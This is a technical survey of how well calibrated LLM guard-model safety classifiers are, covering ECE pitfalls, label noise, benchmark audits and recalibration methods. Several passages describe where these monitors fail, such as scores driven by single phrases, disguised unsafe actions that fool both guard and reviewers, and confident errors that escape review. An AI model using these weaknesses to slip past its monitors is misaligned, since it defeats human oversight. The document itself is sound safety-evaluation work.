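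These calculations assume that cases are independent. If the 100 actions scored 0.2 come from 20 sessions, and the five actions in each session are either all safe or all unsafe, the sample is only as informative as 20 independent actions. The interval grows from 8 points to about 18.

Analysts usually get an interval for the ECE itself by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the labelled cases, with replacement, and recomputing the ECE each time. Hu draws 2,000 samples per model. When actions come in sessions, the analyst should draw whole sessions. Bootstrapping shows how much the ECE varies but doesn't remove its upward bias. Lane describes a variant that keeps the scores and draws new labels from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the variant gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a sample of that size.

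### When the ECE of confidence misses errors in P(unsafe)

Calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee a calibrated P(unsafe), but Liu and colleagues and Hu both compute ECE from confidence.

Suppose 100 messages score 0.1, of which 20 are unsafe, and another 100 score 0.9, all of which are unsafe. The guard model's confidence in its label is 0.9 for every message, and it labels 180 of the 200 correctly, so the ECE of its confidence is 0. But P(unsafe) is 0.1 too low in both groups, so its ECE is 0.1.

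This could change a decision. If a miss does six times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/7, or 0.143. The operator would allow the messages scored 0.1, for a loss of 20 × 6 = 120, although blocking them would bring a loss of only 80.

Let s be a group's score and f its unsafe share. Below 0.5, accuracy minus confidence is (1 − f) − (1 − s), or s − f. Above 0.5, it is f − s. If the scores are too low on both sides of 0.5, or too high on both sides, the two differences have opposite signs and cancel when their confidences fall into the same bin. If the scores are too low on one side and too high on the other, the differences have the same sign and add up. Measuring calibration by confidence is therefore worst at detecting scores that are all too high or all too low. Scores become too high when unsafe cases become rarer and each class keeps its score distribution.

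Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. The gap shows that the model flags far too much, but the two figures can't be read as calibration errors, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE when only one class is counted. Of the 210 unsafe actions in the calibrated example, 140 score 0.7, so the model is right about all of them with a confidence of only 0.7. It is wrong about the other 70 with a confidence of 0.8 or 0.98, which brings the ECE on unsafe actions alone to 0.475.

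### Scores that are too high or too low

ECE treats a score that is 0.1 too high like one that is 0.1 too low, although the first leads to needless blocking and the second to missed dangers. Signed error keeps the direction by leaving out the absolute value:

signed error = Σ (n_b / N) · (f_b − s_b).

For the 1,000 messages, the signed calibration error is 0.018 − 0.055 = −0.037, so the scores are too high overall. Scores that are too low contribute 0.018, and scores that are too high contribute 0.055. The 0.018 comes entirely from the lowest bin, where unsafe messages are 60% more common than the scores imply. The signed error doesn't depend on the bins, because it always equals the share of unsafe messages minus the average score. But Sumler and colleagues warn that a value near zero can result from either good calibration or errors that cancel. Reporting the two parts separately avoids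 this ambiguity.

Scores that are too low can be overconfident. If 20% of the messages that a guard model scores 0.1 are unsafe, the model is overconfident that those messages are safe.

Sumler and colleagues propose a measure that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. It averages (p − y) × ln(p/(1 − p)) over all cases, where p is the score, y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and a positive result indicates overconfidence. An unsafe case with a score of 0.01 adds 4.55 to the sum, while a safe one subtracts only 0.05. But errors can still cancel. For the 200 messages scored 0.1 and 0.9, the first group averages +0.22 and the second −0.22, so the result is zero again.

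Another simple measure of overconfidence is the share of a model's errors made with confidence above 90%. At a threshold of 0.5, the calibrated guard model makes 130 errors on the 1,000 actions, and 10 of them (8%) have a confidence of 0.98. A reviewer who checks only uncertain cases would never see these 10 errors.

A high share of errors made above 90% confidence doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. A model that is 98% confident in every answer and right 98% of the time makes all its errors above 90% confidence, yet it is perfectly calibrated. To test for overconfidence, an analyst should compare the number of confident errors with the number expected from the scores. For 500 actions scored at 98% confidence, the expected number is 10, so a model that made 40 errors would be overconfident.

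### Wrong labels

Suppose reviewers mislabel a random 5% of safe actions and a random 5% of unsafe ones. If a share f of a group is really unsafe, reviewers label 0.95f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.05 + 0.9f of the group unsafe. For the calibrated guard model, this gives the following counts.

| Score | Actions | Really unsafe | Labelled unsafe | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 34 | 6.8% |
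| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 69 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 136 | 68% |

The measured ECE is 0.5 × 0.048 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.037, although the true value is 0. Random label errors pull every frequency towards one half, which makes a calibrated model look overconfident. More labels of the same quality would not remove this error. If a developer recalibrated the model on these labels, the lowest group would get a score of 0.068, more than three times its real risk.

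An error rate of 5% isn't unusually high. Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from the benchmark. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common labels, each model disagreed with about 6% of the original labels. The original label may have been right in some of these cases, and the models may share mistakes that the comparison can't detect.

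If the error rate is known, the analyst can reverse the formula to recover the true rate: (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.02. But for low scores, a small mistake in the assumed error rate changes the result a lot. If reviewers actually get 6% wrong, they will label 7.8% of the lowest group unsafe, and a correction that assumes 5% will give 3.1% instead of 2%.

Label errors that aren't random can make a poorly calibrated guard model look well calibrated. Suppose a guard model gives its 500 lowest-scoring actions a score of 0.02, but 25 of them (5%) are unsafe. If 15 of those are disguised well enough to fool both the guard model and the reviewers, the reviewers find only 10 (2%), which matches the score. This is especially a risk when the same language model labels both the training data and the test data.

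### What a careful report states

An ECE of 0.03 means little unless readers know how it was measured. They need to know what counted as unsafe (for example, a reviewer judging that the action violated a written policy) and how often reviewers disagreed. They also need to know what population the cases came from, how the cases were sampled, and the base rate.

A useful report of expected calibration error (ECE) states whether the ECE is for P(unsafe) or for confidence. It also gives the number and kind of bins, an interval for the ECE, and the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of cases. For the 1,000 actions, that average is 0.013, so a measured ECE of 0.015 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

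The report should also include a reliability diagram, with the number of cases and an interval for each point. Lane recommends placing each point at the average score of its bin, since the middle of the bin can be misleading. For the 1,000 actions, the points would be as follows, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the plus-or-minus formula when unsafe cases are few.

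| Score | Actions | Share unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 20% | 15.9% to 24.9% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 70% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

On a reliability diagram with linear axes, all scores below 0.02 fall in the bottom left corner, where a tenfold error is almost invisible. An operator who allows actions because their scores are very low needs a second diagram with logarithmic axes, and enough labelled low-scoring cases to plot on it.

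## How well calibrated guard models are on labelled benchmarks

Openly available guard models are usually miscalibrated on labelled benchmarks, and many are overconfident. Three tests from 2024 to 2026 showed this with different models, datasets and procedures. In these tests, most guard models had an average ECE between 0.08 and 0.29, meaning their confidence differed from their accuracy by 8 to 29 percentage points on average. All three tests calculated ECE from confidence, so they are poor at detecting scores that are all too high or all too low.

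### The first audit

Liu and colleagues published the first broad audit in October 2024. They tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and sorted the predictions into 15 bins of equal width. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine, so the results are more useful for seeing the general pattern than for choosing a model today.

| Guard model | Prompts, all seven datasets | Prompts, five datasets with both labels | Responses, four datasets |
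|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 | 0.188 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.227 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 |

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses. But two of the seven prompt datasets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only unsafe prompts, and even a perfectly calibrated guard model can have a high ECE when a test includes only one class.

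SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench have a large effect on the ranking. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.063 on HarmBench, while the original Llama Guard's was 0.326 and 0.681. Without these two datasets, Aegis Guard Permissive ranks first, and all six prompt guards fall between 0.155 and 0.207. The audit is therefore good evidence that all six were miscalibrated, but weak evidence that some were much better calibrated than others.

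The same guard model can also be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. WildGuard's ECE was 0.050 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Its calibration wasn't good even on the test prompts of WildGuardMix, the collection its training data came from, where its ECE was 0.197.

Although Liu and colleagues summarise their results as showing overconfidence, their appendix names three exceptions: MD-Judge and the two Aegis models.

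### Adversarial prompts and different chatbots

Liu and colleagues also tested guard models on 602 prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, and on the chatbots' responses. The six prompt guards had an average ECE of 0.508 on the prompts. (The paper's average, 0.540, leaves out WildGuard.) All nine guard models had an average ECE of 0.203 on the responses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial prompts differ more from the training data than the responses do.

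WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 on these prompts even though its F1 was 92.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe cases that the model flags. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors).

An F1 of 0.928 means 0.155 errors for each correct flag, so WildGuard was wrong about at most 13.4% of the prompts. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of errors, because confidence can't exceed 1. If the F1 and the ECE come from the same predictions, most of WildGuard's ECE of 0.349 (at least 0.215) must come from underconfidence, meaning groups in which it was right more often than its confidence implied.

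Calibration also varies with the chatbot that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues divided the responses by chatbot and kept ten groups. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 for Qwen's responses to 0.373 for Koala's, and Llama Guard's ranged from 0.105 for Llama 2's to 0.494 for Solar's. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on responses from only one chatbot perform less well on responses from others.

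The groups contain only 33 to 69 responses each, so chance accounts for part of these differences. Koala's group, for example, has 59 responses. On a sample of that size, a perfectly calibrated guard model would have an average ECE of about 0.03 if its confidence were always near 0.9, and about 0.12 if its confidences were spread evenly across the bins. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.092 and 0.373, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps.

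### Scores that respond to the wrong text

A guard model should give nearly the same score to any two inputs that contain no information about risk. Liu and colleagues tested this with a single space as the prompt. WildGuard gave the space a P(unsafe) of 0.005, while Aegis Guard Defensive gave it 0.706. Replacing the space with the word "unsafe" raised Llama Guard's score from 0.245 to 0.818, although the word alone is not a request.

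In another test, three versions of Llama Guard classified a blank response after each of 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A blank response can't be harmful, so all the scores should have been close to 0. For Llama Guard 3, the average P(unsafe) was 0.371 after the safe prompts and 0.836 after the unsafe ones. The model seems to have been classifying the prompt even when instructed to classify the response.

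*Safety Reconstructed* found the same problem with real text. It paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised Qwen3Guard's average P(unsafe) by 0.386, WildGuard's by 0.292 and Llama Guard 3's by 0.206. For ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses, the increase was less than 0.02.

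A guard model can reasonably use the prompt as evidence when a response is ambiguous, since unsafe prompts probably lead to more unsafe responses. Such a model could be calibrated over all responses, but its scores would be too high for safe answers to alarming questions, such as refusals. An operator who wants to let refusals through would need to check calibration on them separately.

### Guard models and general-purpose models on the same items

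Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark made it possible to compare guard models with ordinary language models on identical items. It takes about 200 items from each of seven datasets, and roughly half are harmful. The items include prompts, responses, descriptions of actions and statements about social groups. Hu asked six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to flag each item.

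These models were all overconfident. On average, their confidence was 94% and their accuracy was 74%.

| Model | ECE | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Errors without review | Errors in the automated half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
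| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

OLMo-2-7B has nearly the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. ECE measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so an inaccurate model can have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. OLMo classifies only 68% of the items correctly, but it is also less confident than the other models.

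Its calibration also varied widely between datasets, which the overall ECE of 0.127 does not show. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses, it missed 94% of the harmful items and had an ECE of 0.446. On Aegis, its ECE was 0.039. Hu calculated the 0.127 by pooling all the items before sorting them into bins, so errors from different datasets could cancel. The average of the seven separate ECEs is 0.172.

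When Hu split ECE by the true label, OLMo's was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, while Llama's was higher on harmless items. These figures don't measure calibration, because each covers only items with the same true label. The miss and false alarm rates show more directly which kind of error a model makes.

Hu compared the general-purpose models with four guard models on six of the datasets. The seventh, which is about whether an action is immoral, doesn't fit a guard model's task.

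| Model | ECE | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 0.205 | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Some of the guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the test data. Without those pairs of model and benchmark, the guard models' average ECE was 0.13, still well below the general-purpose models' 0.205. But Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose average considerably. Without it, that average is about 0.17, slightly better than ShieldGemma's ECE. The evidence therefore supports a moderate advantage for guard models as a group, but not for every guard model.

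ShieldGemma's high miss rate is partly due to a difference in policy. ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails covers 14. A low score for a harm outside ShieldGemma's policy counts as an error on BeaverTails, even though it may correctly estimate the probability that the text violates ShieldGemma's own policy.

The wording of the question also affected the general-purpose models. Each model answers with a letter. When Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on the moral dataset fell from 80% to 2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The order of the options could therefore have greatly changed this model's ECE on that dataset.

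### Using confidence to choose what people review

An operator can send the items a model is least sure about to human reviewers. The last column of the table of general-purpose models gives the error rate on the remaining items when reviewers take the least confident half. The rate falls from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

The reviewed half contains 84% of Qwen's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, compared with the 50% expected if reviewers picked items at random. The two models have almost the same ECE, so ECE doesn't predict how useful review will be. The usefulness of review depends on whether the model's errors tend to have lower confidence than its correct answers, which is a question of ranking.

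Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models, with OLMo's dropping to 0.040. But it was less useful for identifying errors in every model, so an operator might prefer stated confidence for estimating probabilities and token probabilities for choosing items to review.

### Which model costs least

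Hu compared costs at different base rates with the formula

cost per item = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. When the two errors cost the same, OLMo is the cheapest of the six general-purpose models at base rates up to 10%, because it raises so few false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest at 25% and 50%. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo is cheapest only at a base rate of 1%, and Gemma-2-9B is cheapest at 50%.

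The winners include neither the guard models nor the option of having no moderator, though both would have a lower total loss in some of these cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. The table applies the measured error rates to this example, with rounded counts. The guard models' rates come from six datasets and the others from seven, so the comparison is only approximate.

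| Option | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.5 | 3.5 | 82 |
| No moderator | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 130 | 1.1 | 141 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97 | 5.4 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 184 | 0.9 | 193 |

Moderating with OLMo costs 1.5 times as much as allowing every message. These totals assume that the operator follows each model's verdict. If the scores were calibrated to this traffic, the operator could block only the messages with a risk above 1/11, and the expected cost would never exceed that of allowing every message.

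### The best ranking without the best calibration

*Safety Reconstructed* compared 12 existing guard models with a new one, LLaDA-Guard. It measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so AUPRC is high if a model can catch most unsafe cases without flagging many safe ones. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give roughly the base rate of unsafe cases.

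The table lists the existing models by their average AUPRC. One of the ECE datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The fourth column excludes it for the same reason that the datasets of unsafe prompts are excluded.

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE, seven datasets | ECE without PHTest | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.483 |
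| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.940 | 0.142 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.927 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.516 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.353 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.502 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.404 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 1.687 |
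| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.192 | 0.626 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.198 | 0.220 | 0.642 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.508 |

Qwen3Guard 8B is the best of the 12 guard models at ranking inputs by how likely they are to be unsafe, but only seventh by expected calibration error (ECE). Llama Guard 3 has the lowest ECE and is eighth at ranking. Much of Qwen3Guard's miscalibration comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where its ECE is 0.269, compared with 0.032 on a set of responses to XSTest prompts.

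Llama Guard 4's results show why one measure isn't enough. Its ECE is close to the middle of the table, and its average Brier score of 0.127 is much better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. But its log loss is 1.687, much worse than the constant score's 0.693. It must have scored some unsafe examples near 0 or some safe examples near 1, since log loss penalises such errors far more than the Brier score does. An operator who allows actions with very low scores would be exposed to the first kind of error.

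*Safety Reconstructed* also revealed each XSTest prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded how P(unsafe) changed. The scores of existing guard models often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, the phrase was "credit card details", and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

Even a calibrated score can jump suddenly. If 95% of prompts containing a phrase are unsafe in some population, the score should rise sharply when the phrase appears. XSTest is designed to break this connection by using the same alarming words in harmless prompts. The result suggests that the scores depend heavily on single phrases, so their calibration could change when people use those phrases for different purposes. Only the complete prompts have labels, so the result doesn't measure how far off the scores are for unfinished prompts.

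### Guard models for agents

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work, and on two benchmarks where the guard model must apply a policy supplied with the case. AgentDoG is a guard model for trajectories, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard are built to apply supplied policies.

| Guard model | F1, agent trajectories (ATBench) | ECE, ATBench | ECE, PolicyGuardBench | ECE, DynaBench |
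|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 0.71 | 0.336 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| DynaGuard | 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.457 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.10 | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.08 | 0.350 | 0.376 | 0.154 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.07 | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.413 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.07 | 0.450 | 0.152 | 0.082 |

Each of these models has an ECE above 0.3 on at least one benchmark. AgentDoG was made for trajectories and has the highest F1 on them, but its ECE there is 0.336. PolicyGuard, by contrast, has lower ECEs on the two policy benchmarks and a much higher one on trajectories. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.079 on ATBench for their own model, which they trained partly for calibration.

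A guard model that labels everything "safe" with complete confidence has an ECE equal to the share of unsafe cases. This may explain the high ECEs of models with a very low F1. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, for example, probably caught very few unsafe trajectories, so its ECE of 0.492 may mostly reflect the share of unsafe trajectories in ATBench. If only 1% of trajectories were unsafe, a model that confidently labelled them all "safe" would have an ECE of about 0.01 and still miss every unsafe one.

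Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't calculate their ECE, because the companies' interfaces don't provide the token probabilities. Hu had the same problem with GPT-5.4 mini. These benchmark results therefore provide little evidence about the calibration of the strongest commercial models.

ATBench also doesn't test the decision a guard model makes just before an agent acts, since the model reads the whole trajectory. *OSGuard* (2026) comes closer by having guard models sort the actions of computer-using agents into allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a guard, caught 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of the actions it labelled unsafe actually were. DeAction, a guard system built on the same language model, caught 21% with 82% precision. These figures measure the accuracy of verdicts, not probabilities, so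 they can't show whether a fifth of the actions scored 0.2 are unsafe.

Results for trajectories don't convert easily into results for single actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a trajectory as flagged if the guard model intervenes at any step. A model that wrongly flags 1% of safe actions will flag about 18% of safe 20-action trajectories if its errors are independent, and fewer if they cluster.

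Most of these benchmarks also define "unsafe" narrowly. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that current guard models and benchmarks mainly check whether an agent does something forbidden. An agent can also cause harm by omitting a required step, and even a perfectly calibrated score for forbidden actions wouldn't include that risk.

### The same guard model with different ECEs

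The tests often disagree about the ECE of the same guard model on a dataset with the same name.

| Guard model and dataset | Liu and colleagues | *Safety Reconstructed* | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.323 | 0.266 | – |
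| WildGuard, OpenAI moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 | – |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 | – |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 | – |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 0.232 | 0.127 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, OpenAI moderation | – | 0.288 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ToxicChat | – | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, BeaverTails | – | 0.105 | 0.021 |

The largest disagreement in ECE is more than sixfold. Different predictions explain part of it, since the F1 of Qwen3Guard 0.6B on OpenAI's dataset was 66% in *Safety Reconstructed* and 79% in the test by Pham and colleagues. But on BeaverTails the ECEs differ by a factor of five even though the F1 values are almost the same (86.4% and 86.0%).

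Differences in test setup could produce such gaps. *Safety Reconstructed* ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which can shift many scores. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 randomly chosen BeaverTails cases and cut responses off at 500 tokens. Tests can also differ in the number of bins, the instructions and how logits are turned into a score. An ECE of 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for another, measured in different tests, is therefore no evidence that the first is better calibrated.

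Comparisons between models within one test are more consistent. Liu and colleagues and *Safety Reconstructed* both find that Llama Guard 3 has a lower ECE than WildGuard on OpenAI's dataset and ToxicChat, and a higher one on XSTest and BeaverTails, although every ECE value is higher in the earlier test. Both sets of results also suggest that which guard model is better calibrated depends on the data, so an average over datasets is a poor guide to any particular use.

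### What balanced benchmarks can't show

About half of the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful. This helps in estimating both error rates, because a sample of 200 ordinary messages might contain only one or two harmful ones. But the share of harmful items at each score then depends on a base rate that Hu chose.

The effect is large even if each class's score distribution stays the same. The table uses the error rates that Hu measured for two guard models.

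| Share that is harmful | Half of all messages harmful | 1% of all messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Among messages WildGuard flags | 87% | 6.4% |
| Among messages Llama Guard 3 flags | 93% | 12% |
| Among messages WildGuard allows | 11% | 0.13% |
| Among messages Llama Guard 3 allows | 27% | 0.36% |

If Llama Guard 3 gave every message it allows a P(unsafe) of 0.27, those scores would be calibrated on the benchmark but more than 70 times too high in the setting where unsafe messages are rarer. AUPRC also depends on the base rate. For the guard model that scored the 1,000 actions, AUPRC is 0.59 when 21% of actions are unsafe and 0.06 when 1% are, although AUROC is 0.877 in both cases. A guard model with an average AUPRC of 0.941 on benchmarks with many unsafe cases may therefore still raise many false alarms when unsafe cases are rare.

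Correcting the benchmark scores for the new base rate works only if the benchmark's safe and unsafe cases are each typical of real traffic, and often they aren't. The harmless prompts in XSTest and PHTest are designed to resemble dangerous ones. Everyday messages are probably easier to classify, so WildGuard might flag far fewer than 13% of them. The unsafe cases may be easier or harder than real ones, depending on how hard users try to disguise their requests.

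ToxicChat is closer to ordinary use than most of these datasets because its 2,853 prompts come from visitors to a public chatbot demonstration. About 13% of them are toxic. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE on ToxicChat of 0.025 for ShieldGemma 9B, 0.120 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.385 for Granite Guardian 2B, so some guard models can be well calibrated on real messages. But 13% is still far above 1%, and with only 362 toxic prompts the dataset can't show whether one in a thousand messages that score 0.001 is unsafe.

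## Whether adjustment or different training makes scores calibrated

Developers can adjust a miscalibrated guard model's scores after training or train the model differently. Several experiments have measured calibration before and after such a change. Adjustment works best when developers fit it on cases like those the guard model will judge. Some new training methods also lower the calibration error, but most of the evidence for them comes from their inventors.

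### Temperature scaling

Call the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits z. Temperature scaling divides it by one fitted number T:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.982. With T = 4 the logit becomes 1 and the score drops to 0.731.

| Logit | Score | Logit after dividing by 4 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
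| −2 | 0.119 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| −4 | 0.018 | −1 | 0.269 |

Any T above 1 moves every logit closer to 0, and so every score closer to 0.5. The order of the scores stays the same. Logits also keep their signs, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, but decisions at other thresholds can. For example, an operator with a threshold of 0.1 would allow an action with a logit of −4 before this adjustment and block it afterwards.

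A developer chooses the temperature T by running the guard model on labelled cases and keeping the value with the lowest log loss. Suppose a guard model gives only logits of 4 and −4, so its confidence is always 98.2%, but it is right in only 73.1% of cases. The best T is then 4, because dividing the logits by 4 gives 1 and −1, which correspond to 73.1% confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

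### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling can't correct scores when every score is too high or every score is too low. If the base rate falls from 21% to 1% and each class keeps its score distribution, the guard model's previously calibrated scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 all become too high. Only 8.1% of the actions scored 0.7 are then unsafe, but no value of T can move a score from 0.7 to below 0.5. Log loss is lowest at a T of about 0.67, because most actions are now safe and have low scores that should be even lower, but this T also raises the 0.7 to 0.78.

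Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier, fits two numbers instead of one:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

Here a multiplies the logits, as 1/T does, and b shifts them all by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = −3.27, the three scores become 0.0008, 0.009 and 0.081, which match the new frequencies. The order of the scores stays the same as long as a is positive, but decisions at a threshold of 0.5 can change. In this example, the guard model no longer labels anything unsafe.

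The constant b is hard to estimate when unsafe cases are rare. If a is known and all cases have similar scores, the standard error of b is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of unsafe cases. With 15 unsafe cases, it is about 0.26, so the 95% interval for the odds runs from about 40% below the estimate to about 65% above it.

Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the mapping from scores to probabilities that has the lowest squared error on labelled cases, among all mappings that never decrease as the score rises.

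| Original score | Share unsafe | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.175 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.6 |

The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both the merged group's frequency. This creates ties between cases that the guard model had ranked. If chance put the two groups in the wrong order, merging them may also remove a real difference in risk.

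With few labels, isotonic regression can also produce scores of exactly 0. If the 900 lowest-scoring cases in the sample are all safe, they get a score of 0, although up to about 0.3% of cases that score this low could be unsafe.

Most published tests on guard models use temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues chose it as their only method that needs labels because it is simple and effective. The case for using Platt scaling and isotonic regression on guard models therefore rests on the mathematics and their record with other classifiers.

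### The same method with large and small gains

Hu pooled the benchmark's roughly 1,400 items, fitted a separate T for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items, and measured ECE on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Reductions of that size would lower an ECE of 0.2 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

Scores may not be useful even after a large reduction in ECE. Llama-3.1-8B is right about only 54% of the items, so if it is calibrated, its confidence must average about 54% and almost all its scores must lie near 0.5. It also still flags 85% of the harmless items at a threshold of 0.5, and its errors on different datasets can still cancel out in the pooled ECE.

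Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains for guard models. They fitted T on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and used it for all the other datasets because most of those lacked separate validation data. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.263, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 0.161. Even these averages overstate the gains because they include XSTest itself, where Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094. Without XSTest, Llama Guard's average fell by only 0.007.

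The two experiments differ in both their models and their fitting data. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test that helps separate these explanations. They refitted T for three versions of Llama Guard on 100 examples from the training split of WildGuardMix and measured ECE on its test split.

| Guard model and task | No adjustment | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
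| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

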